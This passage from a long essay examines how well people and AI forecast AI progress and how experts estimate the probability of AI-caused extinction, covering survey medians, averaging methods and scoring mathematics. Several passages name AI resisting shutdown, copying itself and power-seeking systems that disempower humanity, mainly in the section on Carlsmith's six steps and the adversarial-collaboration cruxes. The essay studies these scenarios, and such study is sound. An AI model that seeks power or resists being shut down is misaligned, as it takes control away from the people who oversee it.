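Gigerenzer could fairly count this as support, since two rules that ignore almost all information did as well as people who had thought for months. According to the institute, part of the explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed badly on the four AI questions, because it would have predicted that scores would stay at their 2022 levels and that no AI would win gold. A forecaster who used it for everything would have had good average accuracy but missed the most important development of the period.

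The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. That could mean skill at short-range forecasting doesn't carry over to long-range questions. But there were only 38 questions, and the most and least accurate groups differed by just 0.18 standard deviations, so even a real relationship would be hard to detect. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent.

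### The expert panel and Todd's review

In 2025 the institute began a second project, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as monthly surveys of what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public expect from AI. The panel, known as LEAP, has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its questions cover much more than test scores. Those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, for example, include company valuations, hiring and the building of data centres.

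Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months. FrontierMath, in the first row below, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

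| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
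| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already higher than most people's, yet he had not expected a score of 97 percent on FrontierMath until 2030. He says superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who had predicted anything like it, in a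 forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### Were the errors random?

The experts' and superforecasters' predictions about AI's abilities and company revenue were nearly always too low. They underestimated AI in 2022 and again in 2025. If their errors had been random, some predictions would have been too high and others too low.

Forecasts erred in different directions depending on the subject and the forecaster. Todd and most of the forecasters he reviewed expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

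Bolder public claims did worse. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five such claims, and only the prediction that AI would win olympiad gold came true on time. The misses included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90 percent of code by then. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

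Reviewing forecasts before their target dates can also make them seem to underestimate AI progress. In October 2026, Todd could already see that AI had passed some of the levels people expected by December, but a forecast that overestimated progress couldn't be proven wrong until December. Questions about when AI will do something have the same asymmetry, because only a success can settle them before the final deadline. This may exaggerate the pattern a little, but it can't explain a forecast of 32 percent for a test on which AI scored 94 percent three months early.

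Naively extending the recent trend would have corrected much of the bias. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older rate, so he often put his forecast halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. As with METR's time horizon, though, a forecaster extending a trend would still have had to choose which stretch of the past to use.

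### Did the numbers help people correct themselves?

Todd found a second mistake: he had treated a rise in a test score from 2 to 4 percent as comparable with a rise from 10 to 12. The first is a doubling, so it corresponds to a rise from 10 to 20. Suppose a score goes from 5 to 10 percent in six months. A forecaster who adds the same number of points every six months expects 20 percent a year later, while one who keeps doubling expects 40. Doubling works only for low scores, because a score can't exceed 100 percent. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards.

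He could hardly have found either mistake if he had written only that AI would "improve substantially". Still, his evidence is thin, and he is reporting on his own improvement. Three of the five outcomes he formally forecast fell within his ranges, and his forecasts for the other two were far too low. If these were 80 percent ranges and the questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do no better about a quarter of the time.

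Other forecasters noticed their errors more easily than they corrected them. Cotra soon saw that her forecast of METR's time horizon was too low, and the "(again)" in her post's title suggests she had made the same kind of error before. At the AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI 2027 had predicted faster progress for its first year than occurred. Progress then sped up. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Each revision followed from the evidence available, but a reader who relied on any one of these dates would soon have had to change their plans.

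Superforecasters as a group were slow to correct themselves. They had seen AI exceed their expectations after 2022, yet they were still among the slowest in Todd's comparison. LEAP should show more clearly whether people learn, because it can ask its panel the same question again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first such repeat, of a question from the summer of 2025.

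Explicit forecasts exposed a large and consistent error and sometimes its cause, which is the benefit rationalists claim for them, but they didn't prevent the error. A minister who relied on the superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the olympiad would have been badly misinformed about AI, and she would have found no warning of this in their earlier record.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer (2023) writes in *Psychological AI* that complex algorithms "work best in well-defined, stable situations" with large amounts of data, whereas human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. He calls this claim about AI the *stable-world principle*. He gives chess and Go as examples of stable situations. He treats most human behaviour as uncertain, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or who would make someone an ideal partner.

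He doesn't think better technology will remove the limit. In Behavioral Scientist's *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an extract from his 2022 book, he answers the objection that today's algorithms are far better than Google's flu model by saying that the principle applies to all algorithms that use the past to predict "an indeterminable future".

In *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives* (2023), he therefore advises the public to "keep your hands off complex algorithms" for unstable problems such as predicting a virus. In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, he tells people in uncertain situations to avoid current AI applications and solve the problem themselves. The notes to his interview with El Podcast list chess and translation as areas where AI works, and describe claims of imminent AGI as marketing hype. He was still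 discussing stable and unstable worlds in an April 2026 interview with Nahai about the limits of language models.

The principle contains two claims. One is that simple rules predict as well as complex algorithms under uncertainty. Gigerenzer has good evidence for this, some of it from the courts. Researchers built a rule that predicts which defendants will fail to appear for trial, using only their age and number of missed court dates. It did better than human judges and matched machine-learning models that used 64 facts about each defendant.

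Gigerenzer's flu evidence fits the principle less well. In one comparison he cites, no complex model beat the latest official figure at predicting one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network did best at three to four weeks. More can change in four weeks than in one, so on a plain reading of the principle, the simple rule of using the latest figure should have done better against the complex models at the longer range. Gigerenzer replies that the latest figure is useful only while it is recent. That is sensible, but it means instability alone doesn't determine which method predicts best.

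The other claim is that people cope with uncertainty better than AI does. Events in 2026 bear mainly on this one.

### AI that forecasts politics

World politics is about as unstable as anything people try to predict, which makes it a good test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) describes a disagreement about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

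Cowen appears to have been right. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports on a tournament with about fifty questions, such as who would win the elections in Nepal and whether the United States would attack Iran. Humans took the top two places and an AI came third. By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. He says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds of questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

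Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute's benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating. The objection is fair for the benchmark but doesn't apply to live tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a sceptical review of the evidence, cautions against relying on studies that test AI on questions whose answers were already known, since the answers may leak into the test. It also lists four quarterly contests up to mid-2025 in which professionals beat the bots, three of them by a statistically significant margin, but these contests predate the systems Alexander describes.

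Even if the best human teams keep a small lead, this result counts against Gigerenzer's advice. Most people with a question about an uncertain political event are not superforecasters, and would now get a better forecast from a good AI than from their own judgment.

### AI at open-ended work

Other evidence from 2026 looks better for him. Researchers at Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65 percent in October. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. Models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better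 human work. However, the scores are rising fast, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in November.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society changes.

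They draw the line at whether anyone can verify the answer, whereas Gigerenzer draws it at whether the situation is stable. Sorting the evidence both ways shows which line fits it better.

| | Someone can check the answer | The answer is a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Chess and mathematics: AI is better than nearly everyone | Graphic design and research planning: below an employee's standard |
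| Unstable | Political forecasting: AI is about level with the best humans | Little systematic evidence |

AI does well at predicting elections and wars but still falls short at graphic design, which isn't especially unstable. How easily a task's results can be checked explains this pattern better than how stable the task is, probably because developers can train a model by trial and error when they can mark its attempts automatically, as they can with past political questions. The table sorts tasks only roughly, though, and a defender of Gigerenzer could argue that planning research is full of uncertainty and belongs in the bottom row.

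### Could anyone score the principle?

That defence is available because Gigerenzer gives no way to tell in advance whether a task is stable. Languages change, and a good translator has to guess what a writer meant, so a sceptic in 1990 could easily have classed translation as human behaviour. Now that AI translates well, translation is on the list of stable tasks. The same problem arises when a model masters an unfamiliar game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player must work out how each new environment behaves. A reader could count this as success under uncertainty or say that the rules were fixed all along.

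The wording is also compatible with almost any result, because "work best" doesn't specify how well an algorithm must do in an unstable situation to count against the principle, and the principle sets no date. In the slides for a 2021 talk, also called *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer said only that complex models "likely" predict well in stable situations. He reasonably presents the principle as a hypothesis and a first clue to what AI can do, but he also bases firm advice on it.

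Performative Bafflement, in *Human relevance's last gasp*, objects that Gigerenzer's book came out before GPT-4 and doesn't discuss even the language models that existed when he wrote it. This would be a weak criticism of a claim about the algorithms of 2022, but it is a stronger criticism of a principle meant to hold for all algorithms, whatever their size.

Gigerenzer's claim could be made scorable. Independent judges could rate fifty tasks for stability before seeing how AI does on them, and Gigerenzer could state how large a gap he expects between AI's performance on the stable and unstable tasks by a certain date. His group did something similar on a small scale with flu, where it fixed the rule, the data and the measure of error, so a different result would have proved it wrong. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was indisputably wrong. Without such a test, if AI becomes clearly better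 than people at forecasting wars, readers of Gigerenzer could still decide that wars were more predictable than they had seemed.

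## Probabilities of catastrophe that cannot be scored

Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the probability of human extinction, although no outcome will show whether those estimates were good.

### What people answer

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3 percent, about eight times as much. The spread within each group was wider than the gap between the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and the highest superforecaster answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

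Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or a similar outcome in four ways. The median answer was 5 percent for three of the wordings and 10 percent for the fourth. A few high answers raise the mean, which was 16.2 percent for one version of the question according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints from other researchers that the survey leans towards alarm.

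Other surveys of researchers didn't ask for a probability. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that only 3 percent of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. That doesn't contradict a median of 5 percent, since someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and worry more about something likelier. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't translate into a probability either, since one person might want to slow down because of a 1 percent risk, while another might put the risk at 20 percent but think that a pause would fail.

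The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the most recent figures from a forecasting panel. They are for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, a threshold far short of extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid.

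People who work on existential risk give higher figures. Before a 2026 summit on the subject, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the researcher Paul Christiano spoke the same week of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. That phrase does not specify a probability, and he may have meant 2 percent or 40 percent.

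| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or something similar | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same, after rapid progress | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

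The format of the question can matter more than any of these differences. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* quotes a test that accompanied the 2022 tournament. College graduates who answered in percentages gave AI extinction a median of 2 percent. The researchers then told people from the same sample that the chance of being killed by lightning was 1 in 300,000, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. AI Impacts says its result is robust because four wordings gave similar answers, but that agreement is weak evidence if all four wordings led people to answer in percentages.

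titotal thinks people cling to whatever numbers the question brings to mind. A scale of 0 to 100 suggests whole numbers, and lightning suggests tiny odds. He also describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and says there is a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. The man meant to be humble and was wrong by a factor of 700.

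### Eight weeks of argument

If people disagree only because they haven't heard each other's reasons, discussion should bring their views closer. In April and May 2023, researchers tested this with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives each group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

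| | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
| After eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% | About 170 |

Many of those who changed their estimates said that the project's arguments weren't the reason. Both groups could summarise the other side's case well, and the typical sceptic had put in 80 hours, so they had not misunderstood each other. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. If a catastrophe requires such AI, the sceptics' probability of catastrophe once it exists was about 0.13 percent and the concerned group's about 23 percent.

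They also differed on how quickly things would change after that. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. Their estimates were close for the probability of extinction or a large fall in population or well-being over the next thousand years, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

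The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair, a top crux would close only about 1.2 points of their 22.7-percentage-point gap. Participants expected to still disagree about catastrophe almost as much in 2030, even though they expected to know much more about AI by then.

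The researchers traced much of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived, as happened to large mammals when humans reached most continents. The concerned group also put more trust in long theoretical arguments. One reader of the study thought this was unavoidable, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a bad sign. That failure is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because superforecasters badly underestimated AI on the questions that have since resolved.

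Differences in knowledge may also explain some of the disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who were least concerned also tended to be least familiar with ideas from safety research. Reading more might make them more concerned, but it seems just as likely that people who find the danger implausible don't bother to read about it.

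### Carlsmith's six steps

Instead of asking for one number, a forecaster can break the catastrophe into stages. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on the risk up to 2070. In his account, six things have to happen:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, act and understand its situation well enough to gain power.
2. People have strong incentives to build it.
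3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The forecaster estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies:

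P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1–2) × … × P(6 | 1–5)

Carlsmith's step-by-step estimates gave an overall probability of about 5 percent, which he later raised to about 10 percent. Estimating each step separately can show where people disagree. In a later survey that used similar steps, self-described experts differed from the other respondents mainly on the fifth step, to which they gave 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for the whole sample.

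Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps also has a poor reputation, partly because of Nate Silver. In 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent, but Trump won. titotal suspects that Silver overlooked how the stages were connected, since a candidate who gets through three of them is probably strong enough to get through the fourth. The formula allows for this, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, but people find it hard to imagine that those steps have already happened when they estimate the next.

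The number of steps also affects the estimate. The product of six numbers picked at random between 10 and 90 percent averages 1.6 percent. Listing things that must all go *right* has the opposite effect. If survival depends on six conditions, each with an 80 percent chance given the ones before, the chance of catastrophe is 74 percent. Some of the concerned forecasters framed the problem this way. Carlsmith's list also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, such as people deliberately using AI to kill, whose probabilities have to be added.

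### One survey, six answers

Even when people agree on the steps, the result depends on the method used to average their estimates. The health economist Bates showed this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay contest entry. He asked 42 people with an interest in the subject to estimate the chance of each step, assuming that someone builds AGI. Their average answers were 97, 73, 63, 85, 57 and 87 percent, which multiply to 18.7 percent. When he asked directly for the chance that out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe, the average was 23.2 percent. His headline figure, which came from averaging the same survey differently, was 1.6 percent.

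He got it by having a computer pick one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiply the six answers together, and repeat this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the product low. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent give 1.3 percent, even if the sixth answer is 100 percent. He then summarised the 5,000 products with the geometric mean of the odds. This method converts each probability p into odds of p/(1 − p), multiplies all n odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability.

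Readers who commented on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the version on an online forum, asked him to try other calculations.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the direct answers | 23.2% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply random picks, take the ordinary mean | 9.65% |
| Multiply random picks without the lowest answers, take the geometric mean of odds | About 7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
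| Multiply random picks, take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

The right average depends on what the 5,000 products represent. Bates treats them as worlds we might be living in, and says we probably live in one where the risk is below 3 percent. On that reading, he should have used the ordinary mean. Suppose a fair coin flip determined whether the risk is 3 percent or 33 percent. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 33, or 18 percent, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives 11 percent. One reader noticed that Bates had assigned a 7.6 percent probability to worlds where the risk exceeds 35 percent. Those worlds alone contribute 2.7 percentage points, which is more than his overall estimate.

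The geometric mean is easier to defend as a way to combine different people's opinions, and some forecasters favour it because it has done well on questions that resolved. But it gives great weight to very low answers. If nine people say 10 percent and a tenth person says one in a million, the result is 3.4 percent. The random picks also don't represent any one person's opinion. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control at one stage often thinks so at the next, and mixing answers from different people loses that correlation, as Bates acknowledges.

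The tenfold gap between the first and fifth rows is more troubling. Bates says he used the same kind of average for both, and the same people gave the answers, once directly and once step by step. Some missing answers may account for part of the gap. The rest is incoherence, and there is no obvious way to tell which figure, if either, these people believed.

Bates cared more about the spread than the average. He gave the example of a house that has a 50 percent chance of fire each year if a bad electrician wired it and a 1 percent chance if not. The owner should find out who did the wiring before acting on the average. This is good advice if someone can find out. But in the survey, the spread of the products reflects how much 42 people disagreed, and nobody has shown that it matches the range of worlds we could be in.

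### No reference class and no theory

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no method of averaging can make the estimates reliable, because they have no sound basis. They say a forecaster can only appeal to past cases, a theory or her own judgment to convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

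Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases. Their estimate for a customer might vary by 20 percent depending on which drivers they use for comparison, but that is tolerable. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented, but that one could still group it with failed negotiations, treaty withdrawals or forced currency changes. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

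Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Any event belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies don't determine which class to use. Advanced AI is a new technology, and no new technology has yet wiped out humanity. It may also be the arrival of something more intelligent than the existing species, and such arrivals have often gone badly for the species already there. In effect, the sceptics had chosen the first class and the concerned group the second. More data on past technologies would not have settled their disagreement, because the concerned group already accepted the existing data and thought them irrelevant.

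A reference class with many cases can also fail if the event lies far outside it. titotal takes a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of attacks falls steadily as the number of deaths rises, and extends the trend to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. He doesn't believe the figure, because the pattern holds over a thousandfold range of deaths and he had to extend it by another factor of ten million. A slight change in the trend over that range could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

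Theory fills such a gap for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates the size of an impact to its frequency and to the dust it would throw up. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI. They say that estimates based on the brain's computing power rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave in writing and found speculation, for example that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They saw no sign that the forecasters had evidence or models that would make their hunches better than anyone else's.

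They are right that none of this can determine a number, but evidence can raise or lower a credence without determining exactly what it should be. The sceptics in the 2023 study were unimpressed by theory, but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their forecasts. If a test showed an AI system resisting shutdown, it would be odd to ignore the result just because it provides neither a reference class for extinction nor a theory of it.

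### A hundred million questions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain her estimate can't defend it with her record either, because a record can't reveal a habit of overestimating unlikely events. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event and reports it. Another forecaster, G, does the same but never reports a probability below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. They ask how many questions F would need to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G.

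G's floor is ε = 0.01. Her forecasts differ from F's only when the true probability p is below ε. Her expected Brier score is then worse by (ε − p)², which averages ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of all questions have p below ε, so the average gap over all questions is ε³/3, or about 0.0000003. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is −ln of the probability she gave to what happened, and the average gap over all questions is about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

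Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer *different* questions. Each score then depends heavily on luck, with a variance of about 0.1 per question, so luck still shifts the average over N questions by about √(0.1/N). The gap can be detected only if it is larger than this. Ignoring constants, that requires N to be around 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor call such a bias "simply empirically undetectable".

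The result changes if both answer the *same* questions, as people in a tournament usually do. On 99 questions out of 100, F and G give identical answers and get identical scores, so luck cancels out. On the remaining one, G's Brier score is worse by ε² − p² if the event doesn't happen, and better by about 2(ε − p) if it does. Averaged over all questions, the square of this difference is about ε⁴/3. F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead when the expected gap is 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference:

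ε³/3 = 1.645 × √(ε⁴ / 3N)

Solving for N gives 3 × 1.645² / ε², or about 8/ε², which is about 81,000 questions when ε is 0.01. The same steps give about 11/ε² for the logarithmic score.

F and G agree on most of those questions, so most can't help distinguish F from G. If the organisers use only events with a true probability below 1 percent, they need a hundredth as many questions.

| Questions needed | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
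|---|---|---|
| F and G answer different questions | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Both answer the same questions | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Both answer the same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

A rough count confirms the last row. Over 1,000 such questions, F expects about five events and G expects ten. G scores better only if ten or so happen, which has about a 3 percent chance. The organisers don't need to know the true probabilities either. They can pick, before the outcomes are known, the questions on which F and G disagree. Asking each month whether each of the world's 190 or so countries will have a coup would produce a thousand questions in half a year, though coups in neighbouring countries may not be independent.

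So a tournament could catch a forecaster who never goes below 1 percent. It could also help with Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, in which one forecaster says 1 percent and another says one in a million. If events of that kind happened 1 percent of the time, the chance of seeing none in 300 questions would be only 5 percent. Lower floors take more questions to detect, roughly 10/ε for a floor of ε, or about 100,000 for a floor of 1 in 10,000.

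None of this lets us test forecasts of extinction. G's and F's records on coups would show that only G exaggerates the risk of coups. Either might still be right about AI, because nobody knows whether skill at forecasting coups carries over to AI. This is the reference class problem, and a better scoring method doesn't remove it. Nobody has run such a test on the people whose estimates are in dispute either, and the 2022 tournament had far too few questions to serve as one.

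Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up. Someone who says 0 percent and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so they think a forecaster with a range in mind will report the top of it. As they say in a footnote, though, the score rewards reporting the mean. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent should say about 0.5 percent. That looks high next to a typical value of 0.1 percent, but it is the correct probability given what she believes.

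### Doubt cuts both ways

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a good deal of the Bayesian position. They see nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and on this they largely agree with Scott Alexander. They don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones in policy. They object to governments using extinction estimates that nobody can justify to the people whom the resulting policies would burden. They say better evidence could change their minds, but they don't expect it soon.

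Molly Hickman, who helped run the study of sceptics and concerned forecasters, has defended the use of numbers. Like Alexander, she prefers percentages to words such as "negligible", which people interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fair objection that a number can be as open to interpretation as a word. Their example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at *only* 15 percent.

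Hickman's better argument concerns how people change their minds. She imagines one person who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10 percent. AI then helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1 percent chance and raises their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80 percent chance and raises theirs only to 10.2 percent. The factor by which each estimate rises reflects how surprised that person was.

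The example also shows, though she didn't intend it to, that using numbers can expose a mistake. By Bayes' rule, an event with a probability of 1 percent can raise the credence in any hypothesis at most a hundredfold, so the first person, who started at 1 in a million, can't go higher than 1 in 10,000. If 1 in 1,000 feels right after the attack, the estimate before it should have been at least 1 in 100,000. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said "negligible" and then "worrying".

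Hickman also points to Metaculus, a forecasting site where she works. Its users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on 11 February 2022, while newspapers still contradicted each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the site's forecast of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as 5 percent as of March 2026, with about 3 points of that due to AI. But users got new information about Ukraine every week and learned the outcome within months, so their success there is little evidence of whether 3 percent is a good estimate.

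If the estimates are too unreliable to justify alarm, they can't justify calm either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this. They also say that Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015 percent, but this number also lacks a reference class or theory to support it. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle that someone can hold without believing that the risk is small.

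### Information or attitude?

Narayanan and Kapoor say the figures mostly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI". Much of the evidence fits this. People who choose to attend a summit on existential risk give far higher figures than superforecasters. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject, also self-selected, gave a median of around 50 percent on a similar question, ten times the AI researchers' median. A change of format moved the public's median by a factor of 600,000. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Tournament participants' accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to their long-term estimates.

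All of this counts against trusting the *level* of anyone's estimate. Comparisons between one person's estimates are more reliable, because whatever leads her to overstate or understate one probably affects the other too. When the median expert says 2 percent after slow progress and 10 percent after rapid progress, both figures could be ten times too high and the fivefold increase could still be about right. The experts' written reasons also support an increase, since optimists and pessimists alike said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But some of the increase may only reflect a feeling that different scenarios should get different numbers.

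Comparisons between these probabilities are more informative than their absolute levels, but a level is still informative when it comes with reasons. For example, a sceptic who gives 0.1 percent because they expect centuries of gradual change has made claims about the next ten years that people can check, even though nobody can check the 0.1 percent itself.

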